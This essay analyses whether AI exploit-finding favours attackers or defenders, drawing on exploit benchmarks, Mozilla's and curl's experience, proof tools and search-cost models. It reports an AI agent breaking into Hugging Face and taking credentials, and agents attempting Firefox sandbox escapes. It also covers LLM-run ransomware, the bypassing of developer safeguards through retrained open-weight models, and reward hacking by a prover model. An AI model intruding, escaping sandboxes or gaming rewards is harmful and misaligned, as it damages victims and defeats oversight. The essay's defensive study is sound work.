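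Anthropic reported on its security research page that Mythos Preview produced 181 full exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had turned the same flaws into exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* lists three limits on this comparison. Every attempt started from a crash that someone had already found. The test environment left out the browser's sandbox and other protections, which a real attacker would also have to defeat. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and nobody has independently replicated it.

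The system card shows another limit, which is that almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws, whichever category it started from. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, the share of full exploits fell from 72.4 to 4.4 percent, according to hugobowne's transcription of the card's charts, in *Section 3*. Still, 85.2 percent of attempts gained at least partial control. The 181 successes therefore show high reliability on two flaws and much less on the others in the set. This may not matter much to an attacker, because one flaw is enough and choosing the two most promising from a large pile is also a skill.

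Anthropic has since given the same test to newer models:

| Model | Full exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 181 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 221 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | 245 |

Models now score close to the maximum on the test. Some of the objections to it don't apply to ExploitBench, which outside researchers designed and which leaves several protections switched on. ExploitBench consists of 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview reached the top level, running arbitrary commands, on 21 of the 41, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two. In Anthropic's own runs, Mythos 5.1 reached that level in 222 of 410 attempts. These attempts also began from known flaws.

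It is less clear that the models improved because exploits are easy to score. Opus 5 succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the Firefox test, but its system card states that Anthropic did not train it specifically for security tasks and attributes its skill at them to general gains. Those gains may come from reinforcement learning on programming, where tests supply the reward, so Wei's law could still explain them. But a general gain in programming skill helps people write repairs as well as exploits.

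In another test in the Mythos 5.1 card, models try to find and exploit flaws in 228 open-source projects without hints. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all triggered a crash or better in about 79 percent of attempts, but they took control of the program's execution 17, 13 and 4 times respectively. A sanitizer can score a crash as easily as a benchmark can score a full exploit, so ease of checking does not explain why only exploitation improved. The models may already have found most of the crashes within reach.

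Anthropic puts filters on the public version of Mythos 5.1 to block work of this kind. Montenegro expects such restrictions to delay attackers for a limited time. He cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer's filters, are four to seven months behind the leading models on security tasks. A year earlier the gap was six to ten months.

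### The attacker's copy and the real target

Each of these tests checks the exploit on a copy of the program that the tester controls. To break into an organisation, an attacker needs the exploit to work on the organisation's own machine, which may run a different version, have different settings or have protections that the copy lacks. For a browser or an open-source library, success on a copy is good evidence that the exploit will work, since anyone can install the version that the victim uses. For a bank's internal software, the attacker may have no copy. Failed attempts on a live machine can also crash it or alert someone.

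A successful run also doesn't show how much harm a flaw can do in practice. Help Net Security examined 27 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in open-source software and that are now listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The model had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after outside review. In one case, the software's maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

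Outside partners of Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview on simulated networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that no other leading model had completed, and that the partners estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. These simulations had no active defenders and little monitoring. The model failed to complete a simulation of industrial control systems, and in another test it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

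However, Montenegro describes how an AI agent broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took credentials over a weekend in July 2026. OpenAI later traced the activity to one of its unreleased models. This case shows that skill learned on copies can carry over to real systems, but we can't tell from one case how often it does.

### Which kinds of defence lack a signal

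Saghir's argument is strongest for intrusion detection, because his log-reading agent isn't given the right answers. But proving a program memory-safe is also defence, and the proof checker's verdict could serve as a training signal too. Montenegro makes a similar point about ordinary security work. He expects defenders to spend less on detection and more on measures whose success they can check, such as repairing a specific hole, cutting the network paths between machines, or replacing passwords with login methods that a fake website cannot capture.

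Even for detection, a defender can have a training signal when nobody can verify the universal claim, because the signal has to track quality but need not prove anything. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 known attacks in a stream of logs and scores an agent by how many it catches. The score is exact for those attacks, but it doesn't measure how well the agent detects kinds of attack the developer never thought of. Saghir stresses this limit when he discusses training attacking and defending agents against each other, and concludes that defence becomes "measurably improvable, not verifiably complete". The limit reduces assurance, but the defender can still learn from the score, so it gives much less support to the prediction that attacking skill must improve faster.

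Wei writes that preparation can make a task easier to verify, as an answer key does for a mathematics contest, and Epp urges defenders to do this deliberately. For example, he suggests planting fake passwords that no legitimate user has reason to try, so that any use of one is almost certainly an attack. As evidence that checks matter, he compares two AI systems. Google's Sec-Gemini reconstructs attacks from logs, and about 12 percent of what it reports is correct. Microsoft's Project Ire classifies Windows drivers, uses analysis tools and a separate checking agent to test its claims, and reaches 98 percent. Epp credits the checks for the difference, but judging one file is also easier than piecing together a break-in from millions of log entries, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the checks.

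Matthias, a reader who replied below Epp's essay, points out a kind of attack that such checks miss. Many intruders log in with valid stolen credentials and use the company's own administrative tools, so the rules allow every action they take. Only their intention is wrong, and no mechanical check of their actions will find it. A planted password catches only intruders who try it, so it misses those who already have a real one.

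### A contest with both sides on the same clock

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested the claim that attackers have an advantage by having AI agents attack and defend at the same time. They used a platform run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines with flaws in them and had 15 minutes to break into the other team's machine while protecting their own. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrative access to its machine, while the attacker had only the network address of the opponent's. The platform deducted points when a team's services stopped working. The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role.

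| Outcome | Teams out of 46 | Share | p-value against break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% | |
| Defender repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 0.019 |
| Defender repaired a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% | 0.81 |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% | 0.21 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two rates were equal, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Defenders therefore did significantly better than attackers under the easiest definition of success, but they lost that lead once they had to keep their services running. The defending agent had often changed settings unrelated to the flaw and broken something, such as remote access to the machine. The researchers conclude that an inherent attacker advantage is "empirically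 unsubstantiated".

The data don't rule out an attacker advantage either. On the strictest definition, attackers were ahead by 13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.6 points behind to 29.7 points ahead, which is consistent with a large attacker advantage or none. The sample is also effectively smaller than 46 results, because they come from 23 matches on 20 different machines, and two teams facing the same machine are likely to get similar results.

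The definition of a successful defence matters more than the statistics. A defender who repaired one flaw may have left five others open, so "repaired at least one flaw" is an existential claim, the kind that was supposed to favour attackers. The strictest definition errs the other way, giving no credit to a defender who repaired nothing but whose machine nobody entered. If success means only that the opponent did not get in, defenders succeeded in 33 of 46 cases. That figure overstates how well they defended, since some attackers failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, such as trouble with their own tools, and people sometimes had to step in to guide them.

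Defenders' success rate fell from 54.3 to 23.9 percent when they also had to keep a service running, an obligation that attackers did not have. This supports one part of the case made by Guo and colleagues. The study could not test another part, that real organisations are slow to make repairs, because both sides had the same 15 minutes and a defender could change its machine at once. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their result extends to older systems in everyday use. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software that the study tested, and the researchers recommend that defenders adopt it.

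The contest also measured how well one model did each job at a single point in time, whereas Saghir's prediction is about which skill improves faster. Testing the prediction would require running the same matches with a series of newer models, but Hack The Box closed the platform in June 2025.

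## The case that defenders can use exploits first

In the Hack The Box matches, attackers and defenders started at the same moment. A software company can start earlier, by searching its own program for flaws before anyone outside has a copy. It also has the source code, which outsiders often lack, and one repair protects every user who installs it. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay, that a defender who finds an exploitable flaw can repair it and deny it to attackers forever.

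An exploit is also a useful bug report, since a maintainer can run it to see the failure and run it again to test the repair. But defenders don't need a finished exploit. They can repair a memory error as soon as a sanitizer reports it, while an attacker still has to turn the error into control of the program, which in a browser usually requires combining several flaws.

### Firefox 150

Mozilla has documented this approach in unusual detail for its Firefox browser. The work began as a collaboration with Anthropic, which sent Mozilla a first set of flaws in February 2026. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the collaboration used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan the browser, which led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 in April.

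Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains the method. Older models that only read the code had raised too many false alarms. The newer system tells an AI agent that one part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The agent runs its own tests and drops any suspected bug it can't reproduce. Many agents work in parallel, each on its own virtual machine and file, and engineers then remove duplicates, judge severity and write fixes. One of the flaws they found resembles the wrapped sum in the buffer function. A web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows could overflow a 16-bit number, and fuzzers had missed this for years.

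Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw. Mozilla's engineers seldom build exploits to check the ratings. They rate a flaw high when AddressSanitizer reports a typical memory error, on the assumption that someone could exploit it with enough effort. So the 271 findings show that Firefox had flaws, but most of these flaws would not have let an attacker take over the browser on their own.

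Mozilla concludes from this experience that defenders can now win "decisively". It argues that attackers used to have an advantage with bugs that only people could find, because an attacker could spend months of expert work on one bug while a defender had to find them all. In Mozilla's view, that advantage shrinks once a machine can find the same bugs cheaply, and "the defects are finite". Mozilla reports that it knows of no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and that the model found none beyond the reach of an elite human researcher. The second observation is weaker evidence, since recognising that an expert could have found a bug is easier than finding it. A finite number of defects can also be very large, and Mozilla acknowledges that it hasn't found all of Firefox's.

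Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. An earlier design change also gave some protection. Human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering prototypes, JavaScript objects that pass their behaviour on to others, in a privileged part of the browser, so Mozilla froze all these prototypes by default. The agents' logs showed many attempts to escape the same way, and the frozen prototypes stopped them.

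### Bug reports with and without a witness

A report that describes a flaw but includes no input to trigger it can take experts hours to assess. The best-known case is curl, a program and library for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report occupied three or four of the team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Only about 5 percent of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each genuine one. About a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for fluent machine-written accounts of flaws that don't exist.

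If a report comes with an input, a machine can run it under a sanitizer and discard the report when nothing fails, before anyone reads it. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla explains in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that such a pipeline filters out false reports very reliably "so long as you have a clearly defined success condition". That condition has to exclude failures that no attacker could cause, such as those that occur when a test passes an internal function values that the rest of the program would never send. When Mozilla's agents look for ways out of the sandbox, they may therefore alter only the Firefox code that runs inside it, which an attacker at that stage would already control. *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, from the cryptographic software auditing firm zkSecurity, warns that even an AI-written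 proof of concept can be slop.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for vulnerability reports and moved them from HackerOne, a platform for private reports, to GitHub. It reversed the move a month later but did not restore the payments (*curl security moves again*, 2026). By then the reports were changing. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that false AI reports have practically disappeared since the spring, and that good inputs for reproducing a bug, once the hard part of a reporter's work, now take "a prompt or two".

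The maintainers' workload grew anyway. Stenberg, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *26th May 2026* (2026), says reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. In July the project temporarily stopped accepting reports, according to a press release from AISLE (2026), a company whose AI system searches code for flaws.

A batch that arrived on 5 November shows what a witness can't settle. At curl's request, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects for flaws, had examined the code, and it reported 45 vulnerabilities with inputs to reproduce them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

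| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security consequence | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| The reverse of the truth | 1 |

The last report proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. In 41 of the 45 cases curl did have a problem, so the inputs correctly showed misbehaviour, but they couldn't show that it would harm anyone. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI systems construct sequences and combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Mozilla can avoid most of the work of judging whether a bug is harmful by treating every serious memory error as dangerous, but that takes far more engineers than curl has.

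Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help to assess and fix them, and to report only high and critical ones privately. Stenberg concedes that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. He considered dismissing low-severity flaws altogether, but if curl refuses to list a real flaw in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, the catalogue's appeals process lets someone else list it. curl also tells reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI-generated text.

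### Proving an exploit without showing it

An exploit that convinces a vendor also gives everyone who reads the report a way to attack. The finder may not trust the vendor's staff, or may want the vendor to commit to a repair first. A zero-knowledge proof, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s, convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For the buffer function, the statement could be "I know two 32-bit numbers that pass the check and make the copy leave the buffer." A typical proof goes as follows:

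1. The finder and the vendor agree on the exact program, a model of the machine, and the condition that counts as a failure.
2. The finder runs the exploit in private and records the contents of the registers and memory at every step.
3. The finder sends a commitment, a short string that fixes this record without disclosing it.
4. Both translate the machine's rules into equations. The equations hold only if each step in the record follows from the one before and some step meets the failure condition.
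5. The vendor picks random numbers, and the finder uses them to combine all the equations into a few and answers with values masked by random noise.

If even one equation is false, the combined equations will almost certainly be false, because the finder committed to the record before seeing the random numbers. The noise hides the record. The finder can also derive the random numbers from a hash of the commitment, so that anyone can check the proof later.

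Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues did this for real software in *Cheesecloth* (2023). They produced zero-knowledge proofs of Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked memory from the encryption library OpenSSL, and of a memory error in the video software FFmpeg. Both flaws were already public. A proof has to account for every step of the run, so it takes far more computation than the run itself. Cheesecloth reduces that computation partly by revealing some information about which parts of the program the exploit passes through.

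A vendor can't repair a flaw from a zero-knowledge proof that an exploit exists, so the finder still has to disclose the details eventually. Like an ordinary reproducing input, the proof doesn't show how serious the flaw is. The vendor also learns that searching this program further will succeed, as does the public if the finder publishes the proof. That hint becomes more useful as searching gets easier. The checking software must be correct too. zkSecurity reports that the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems came in 2026. Well-meaning hackers used one to rescue about $1.5 million, and a thief carried out the other. In both cases the developers had not completed the cryptographic setup correctly.

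### Spending more than the attacker

If a machine can search for exploits and check them, anyone can pay for more searching. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the writer Drew Breunig argues that to harden a system, defenders must therefore spend more on finding exploits than attackers will. He compares this to cryptocurrency mining, where success depends on raw computation.

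Breunig relies on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. An attempt cost about $12,500, and the institute saw no sign of diminishing returns up to that budget. But the test involved moving through a network, and returns may not hold up as well when a model searches one program's source code for flaws.

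He concludes that companies depending on the same open-source library can pool their spending on it, so the library may end up safer than a replacement that one company writes for itself, although a popular library also attracts more attackers. He also concludes that the market value of an exploit limits what attackers will spend, and that this limit sets the price of defence.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the database Redis, disputes the comparison to mining on his blog, antirez. He argues that a miner who does enough computation is certain to succeed, but repeated runs of one model on one program soon stop producing anything new, and then the model's ability is the limit. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which combines a missing check, an integer overflow and a branch that should be unreachable. He reports that weaker models sometimes identify one of these but never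 how they fit together, however long they run. In his view, the side with the better model, or earlier access to it, wins.

### A model of two searches

A small calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows when outspending works. Suppose that a program has ten bugs and that each run of a search finds any given bug with probability q, independently of everything else. The defender makes D runs and fixes every bug found, and then the attacker makes A runs. A particular bug helps the attacker only if it survives all D runs and then turns up in at least one of the A runs:

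```
chance for one bug:         s = (1 − q)^D × (1 − (1 − q)^A)
chance for any of the ten:  1 − (1 − s)^10
```

With 30 attacker runs, the attacker's chance of finding a remaining bug is:

| q | No defender runs | 30 defender runs | 60 defender runs | Defender runs needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 34% | 1.7% | 66 |
| 0.01 | 95.1% | 88.2% | 78.5% | 553 |
| 0.001 | 25.9% | 25.3% | 24.6% | 3,381 |

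When bugs are easy to find, a defender who matches the attacker's effort still faces a 34 percent risk, and one who doubles that effort faces almost none. When bugs are hard to find, the same 60 runs achieve almost nothing, because search removes common bugs and leaves rare ones. The middle row is worst for a defender with a modest budget, because its bugs are rare enough to survive 60 runs but common enough for the attacker to find.

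The model is generous to defenders because it assumes that they fix everything they find. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic's search had found, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. Sanfilippo's objection also fits into the model. If an AI model can't understand a particular bug, q is zero, and no number of runs helps. If the attacker has a better AI model, q can be zero for the defender and 0.1 for the attacker.

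In the bottom row, the owner of one program faces a risk of about 25 percent whatever happens. But an attacker who doesn't care which program they break into could make thirty runs against each of 100 such programs, and would break into about 25 of them.

### Teaching defenders' agents to attack

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that software security has depended on a shortage of skilled attackers, who concentrated on valuable targets or used generic tools against everyone else. It argues that AI agents make tailored attacks on thousands of minor targets profitable even if most attempts fail. PeckShield, a company that tracks cryptocurrency thefts, counted 16 hacks in January 2026 and 50 in August, while total losses in August were about half those of July. These figures, quoted by zkSecurity, fit the paper's argument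 but don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

Zhuo and colleagues then examine the safeguards that AI developers use, such as filtering training data, training models to refuse, screening outputs and restricting access. Each depends on the developer keeping control of the model, so it fails against an attacker who runs an open-weight model and can retrain it. Zhuo and colleagues consider such attacks inevitable, so they want defenders to build their own attacking agents and use them to predict which flaws attackers will exploit. They propose benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained to attack instead of scripted workflows, and rules that confine these agents to audited practice networks. Defensive-only agents would then learn from what the attacking agents discover.

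A defender's need for attacking agents depends on how many flaws it can fix. Mozilla fixes the flaws its agents find without working out whether each is exploitable, so it has little use for predictions of exploitability. A project like curl, with 45 reports and few people, would gain a good deal from knowing which five matter. The division between attacking and defensive-only agents is harder to justify, because an agent that can find a flaw and write an input to trigger it has already done much of an attacker's work.

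Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, accept that these AI agents may eventually spread good defensive practice, but expect them to favour attackers in the short term. They point out that the tools cost little to start using and now require much less skill. As evidence of misuse, they cite JadePuffer, a July 2026 operation that they describe as the first documented case of ransomware (which locks up a victim's data and demands payment) carried out entirely by a language model.

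### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security researchers argued long before AI about whether finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply. In 2014 Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces what attackers can use, but if they are plentiful, an attacker who loses one finds another. That year Dan Geer, another security researcher, proposed that the US government buy vulnerabilities at ten times any competing offer and publish them all, which makes sense only if they are sparse. In his 2026 essay Schneier still lists the number of vulnerabilities among the unknowns.

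In the model, how hard each bug is to find seems to matter as well as how many there are. With only ten bugs at q = 0.001, finding and fixing them barely changes the attacker's chances until the defender has made thousands of runs.

The older evidence is mixed. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla found no clear sign in public records that discoveries slow down as a program ages, and he doubted that looking for vulnerabilities was worthwhile. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied 15 releases of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. They found strong statistical evidence that new reports of flaws already present at the start of the study were becoming less frequent. The decline was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for these flaws. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found was in OpenBSD for most of the period they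 studied, but no one reported it.

A succession of AI searches of curl in 2026 gives more recent evidence:

| Month | Searcher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Mythos Preview | 1 vulnerability |
| June | An engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI for a week | 22 issues, 1 confirmed as a vulnerability by 12 June |
| August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | nothing further |
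| August | AISLE | 29 reports, of which 6 soon became CVEs |
| November | Anthropic's OSS-Scanner | 45 reports, 5 low-severity vulnerabilities |

The May result comes from AISLE's account of its June findings, and the June result from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes Stenberg's message of 24 August that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE began its search after that. Fort co-founded AISLE and has a product to sell, but Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, confirms that the company's work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person.

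An empty list therefore meant that particular systems could find nothing more, as Sanfilippo predicted, and not that curl had no flaws left. The 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, more than the June record of 18, so the supply shows no sign of running out. But searching also increased during the year, and more searching produces more finds even when fewer flaws remain. The low severity of November's five might mean that serious flaws are becoming rare, or only that this scanner misses them.

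### Estimating what a search has missed

Marcel Böhme, who expects flaws in every large system partly because of Gödel's and Rice's theorems, has also worked on estimating the remaining risk from the record of a fuzzing run. The method comes from Good and Turing's work in statistics, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 50 of them each took a path through the program that no other input took. An input picked at random from the million has a 50 in a million chance of being the only one on its path. The next input has about the same chance, one in 20,000, of taking a new path. An input that triggers an undiscovered bug would normally take a new path too, so the chance that the next input finds one is at most about one in 20,000.

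This estimate assumes that the fuzzer always chooses inputs in the same way, but modern fuzzers learn by altering inputs that reached new code, so their chance of reaching a given bug rises as they run. Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz showed in 2021 that the simple estimate is far too low for such fuzzers. An engineer who relies on it might need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. They proposed corrected estimators. Even a good estimate covers only what this fuzzer would find next, so it gives little warning of a flaw that fuzzers keep missing, like the one in Suricata.

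In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Brandon Falk ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs for more than four years of processor time in total. Twice as many machines found the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two. One would expect this if the values of q for a program's bugs are spread over many orders of magnitude, with about as many between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1.

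The model can use that pattern in place of a single q. If there are k bugs for every factor of ten in q, adding up the chances over all of them gives a simple approximation:

```
expected number of remaining bugs the attacker finds  ≈  k × log10(1 + A/D)
```

The number of bugs left for the attacker to find depends only on the ratio of the attacker's runs to the defender's, which is a more exact form of Breunig's rule. With k = 10, a defender who makes as many runs as the attacker leaves about three bugs on average, one who makes ten times as many leaves 0.4, and one who makes a hundred times as many leaves 0.04. This assumes that A counts every attacker's runs and that both sides have equally good search tools.

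The formula also assumes that nobody changes the program. In OpenBSD, 38 percent of the vulnerabilities that Ozment and Schechter counted came from code that developers added during the study period.

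## The case that machine-checked proofs help defenders more

A defender who looks for exploits never finishes, because attackers keep looking too and developers keep adding code. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google, argues that finding and fixing bugs has inherent limits even when advanced AI does it, whereas a proof rules out every attack that would violate the proved property. Such proofs have been rare because experts needed years to write them. Chaudhuri and colleagues think AI can remove that obstacle, since Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

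### Proofs from authors nobody trusts

Complexity theorists call the two parties in this arrangement Merlin, who has unlimited skill but may lie, and Arthur, who has little time and believes only what he can check. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) borrows the names for a test of AI agents. Merlin is an agent that produces a single file, such as a Lean proof or a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Arthur is an ordinary checking program that accepts a Lean file only if it is at most 256 kilobytes and its proof depends on no axioms.

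Once a machine has checked a proof, people need to read only what the theorem claims. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), agents based on Claude and GPT translated statements from research papers into Lean and proved them. The researchers reviewed the statements, assumptions and definitions but not the proofs. They caught a protocol that computed a secret key by hashing Alice's and Bob's strings together, although neither party had both strings. Lean's kernel could not catch this error because the logic was sound.

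Checking sometimes takes a lot of computation. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) settles how many multiplications it takes to multiply two 3x3 matrices in arithmetic modulo 2, and the computation took about 478,000 processor-hours, or 55 years on one processor. To save time, the proof uses a Lean feature that accepts a compiled program's result without a kernel check. The researchers showed the danger with a toy example in which outdated compiled code led Lean to accept a proof of `False`. They also produced a version in which the kernel evaluates every check.

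### Training on the kernel's verdict

Saghir argues that cheap checking favors attackers because it is hard to reward an agent that reports "all clear". Requiring a Lean proof with the report removes this difficulty, because an agent that always answers "safe" earns nothing without a proof the kernel accepts. Proofs meet most of Wei's conditions for easy training as well as exploits do, but it is harder to give partial credit for them. Lean can list the goals that remain, but one of them may be harder than all the finished ones.

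DeepMind's AlphaProof, a system for proving mathematical theorems, shows how such training works:

1. The developers trained a network with 3 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs.
2. A Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem.
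3. For each statement, the network proposed tactics. Lean ran them and returned the goals that remained, and a search program followed the most promising branches towards a proof or a disproof.
4. Each success became a training example, which made the tactics in it more likely, so the network could solve harder statements in later rounds.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest one. Together, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, a separate system for geometry, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, far longer than the contest allows.

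The translator got only about 60 percent of representative olympiad problems right on its first try. These errors did little harm in training, because the system could still practice on a mistranslated problem and the kernel would still check its proofs correctly. Such errors matter more to a defender, because a proof of a mistranslated security goal may protect nothing.

The reward also has to come from a strict check, because a model rewarded whenever a file compiles could learn the tricks of a dishonest author. *AXLE* (2026) describes a set of online tools for Lean. One of them compares the file with a separate statement of the theorem, but it doesn't defend against files that insert unchecked declarations into Lean's memory. The comparator tool that Lean's manual recommends is safer. Kernel flaws like the two from July remain a risk, because a model in training makes an enormous number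 of attempts and needs to stumble on such a flaw only once.

### What a proof does to the attacker's budget

In the model of two searches, the attacker's chance of success depended on how many runs each side could afford. A proof removes every bug of the kind it covers, so for those bugs the attacker's chance is zero, whether the attacker makes thirty runs or a billion, and even if the attacker has a better AI model. The gain is largest for rare bugs (q = 0.001), where a defender would otherwise need thousands of runs to lower the attacker's chance much.

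Cryptography is a partial exception. Anyone with unlimited computing power can break most encryption by trying every key, so theorems about it usually cover only attackers with limited computing power, and they assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. A theorem does not cover an attacker who can solve a problem it assumes is hard.

An AI system rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under one gigabyte and at every compression level. A programmer who writes at kirancodes.me then fuzzed the result and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. According to figures quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the library's own code,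 and both bugs found lay outside what the proofs covered. The theorem doesn't fully explain this result, because it covers only data that the library compressed itself, while a fuzzer sends arbitrary input, and Lean already prevents most out-of-bounds access.

### What a failed proof shows

A defender can learn from a proof attempt that fails. The faulty check in the buffer function limits only the remainder left after the sum wraps, so a proof for 32-bit numbers has to consider two cases:

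```
offset + length < 2^32     the remainder equals the sum     proved
offset + length ≥ 2^32     the sum has wrapped              no way to continue
```

The unfinished case describes the vulnerability. Every pair of numbers that falls into it and passes the check is an exploit, including the pair 4,294,967,200 and 200. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports bugs found during this kind of work. Syme's automated workflow at GitHub wrote specifications and proofs for three existing codebases with almost no human labour. It produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot software.

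But a proof attempt can also fail because the prover isn't good enough, or because the specification asks for something the program was never supposed to do. To show that the program really violates the specification, the prover has to prove the opposite claim. *Whiel* (2026) describes a tool that can do this for Hoare triples about programs in its own language. If the tool's search finds a proof, it rebuilds the proof in Lean, and the kernel checks a theorem that the triple is valid. If the search finds a counterexample, the tool reruns it inside the kernel, which checks a theorem that the triple is invalid. The user has to trust only the kernel and the Lean definitions of the language and validity. Lean can express both claims, whereas Hoare's logic and O'Hearn's each cover only one.

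### From Fermat's Last Theorem to programs

Mathematics gives the best measure of the scale AI provers have reached. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been translating a proof into Lean since 2024 and expected to need years. Dozens of Claude agents completed the machine-checked proof in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and the final proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

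The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the theorem statements and their dependencies. Machine checking makes this division of labour possible, since an agent can build on another agent's theorem without reading its proof. The finished proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator confirmed that its statement matches the one in Mathlib.

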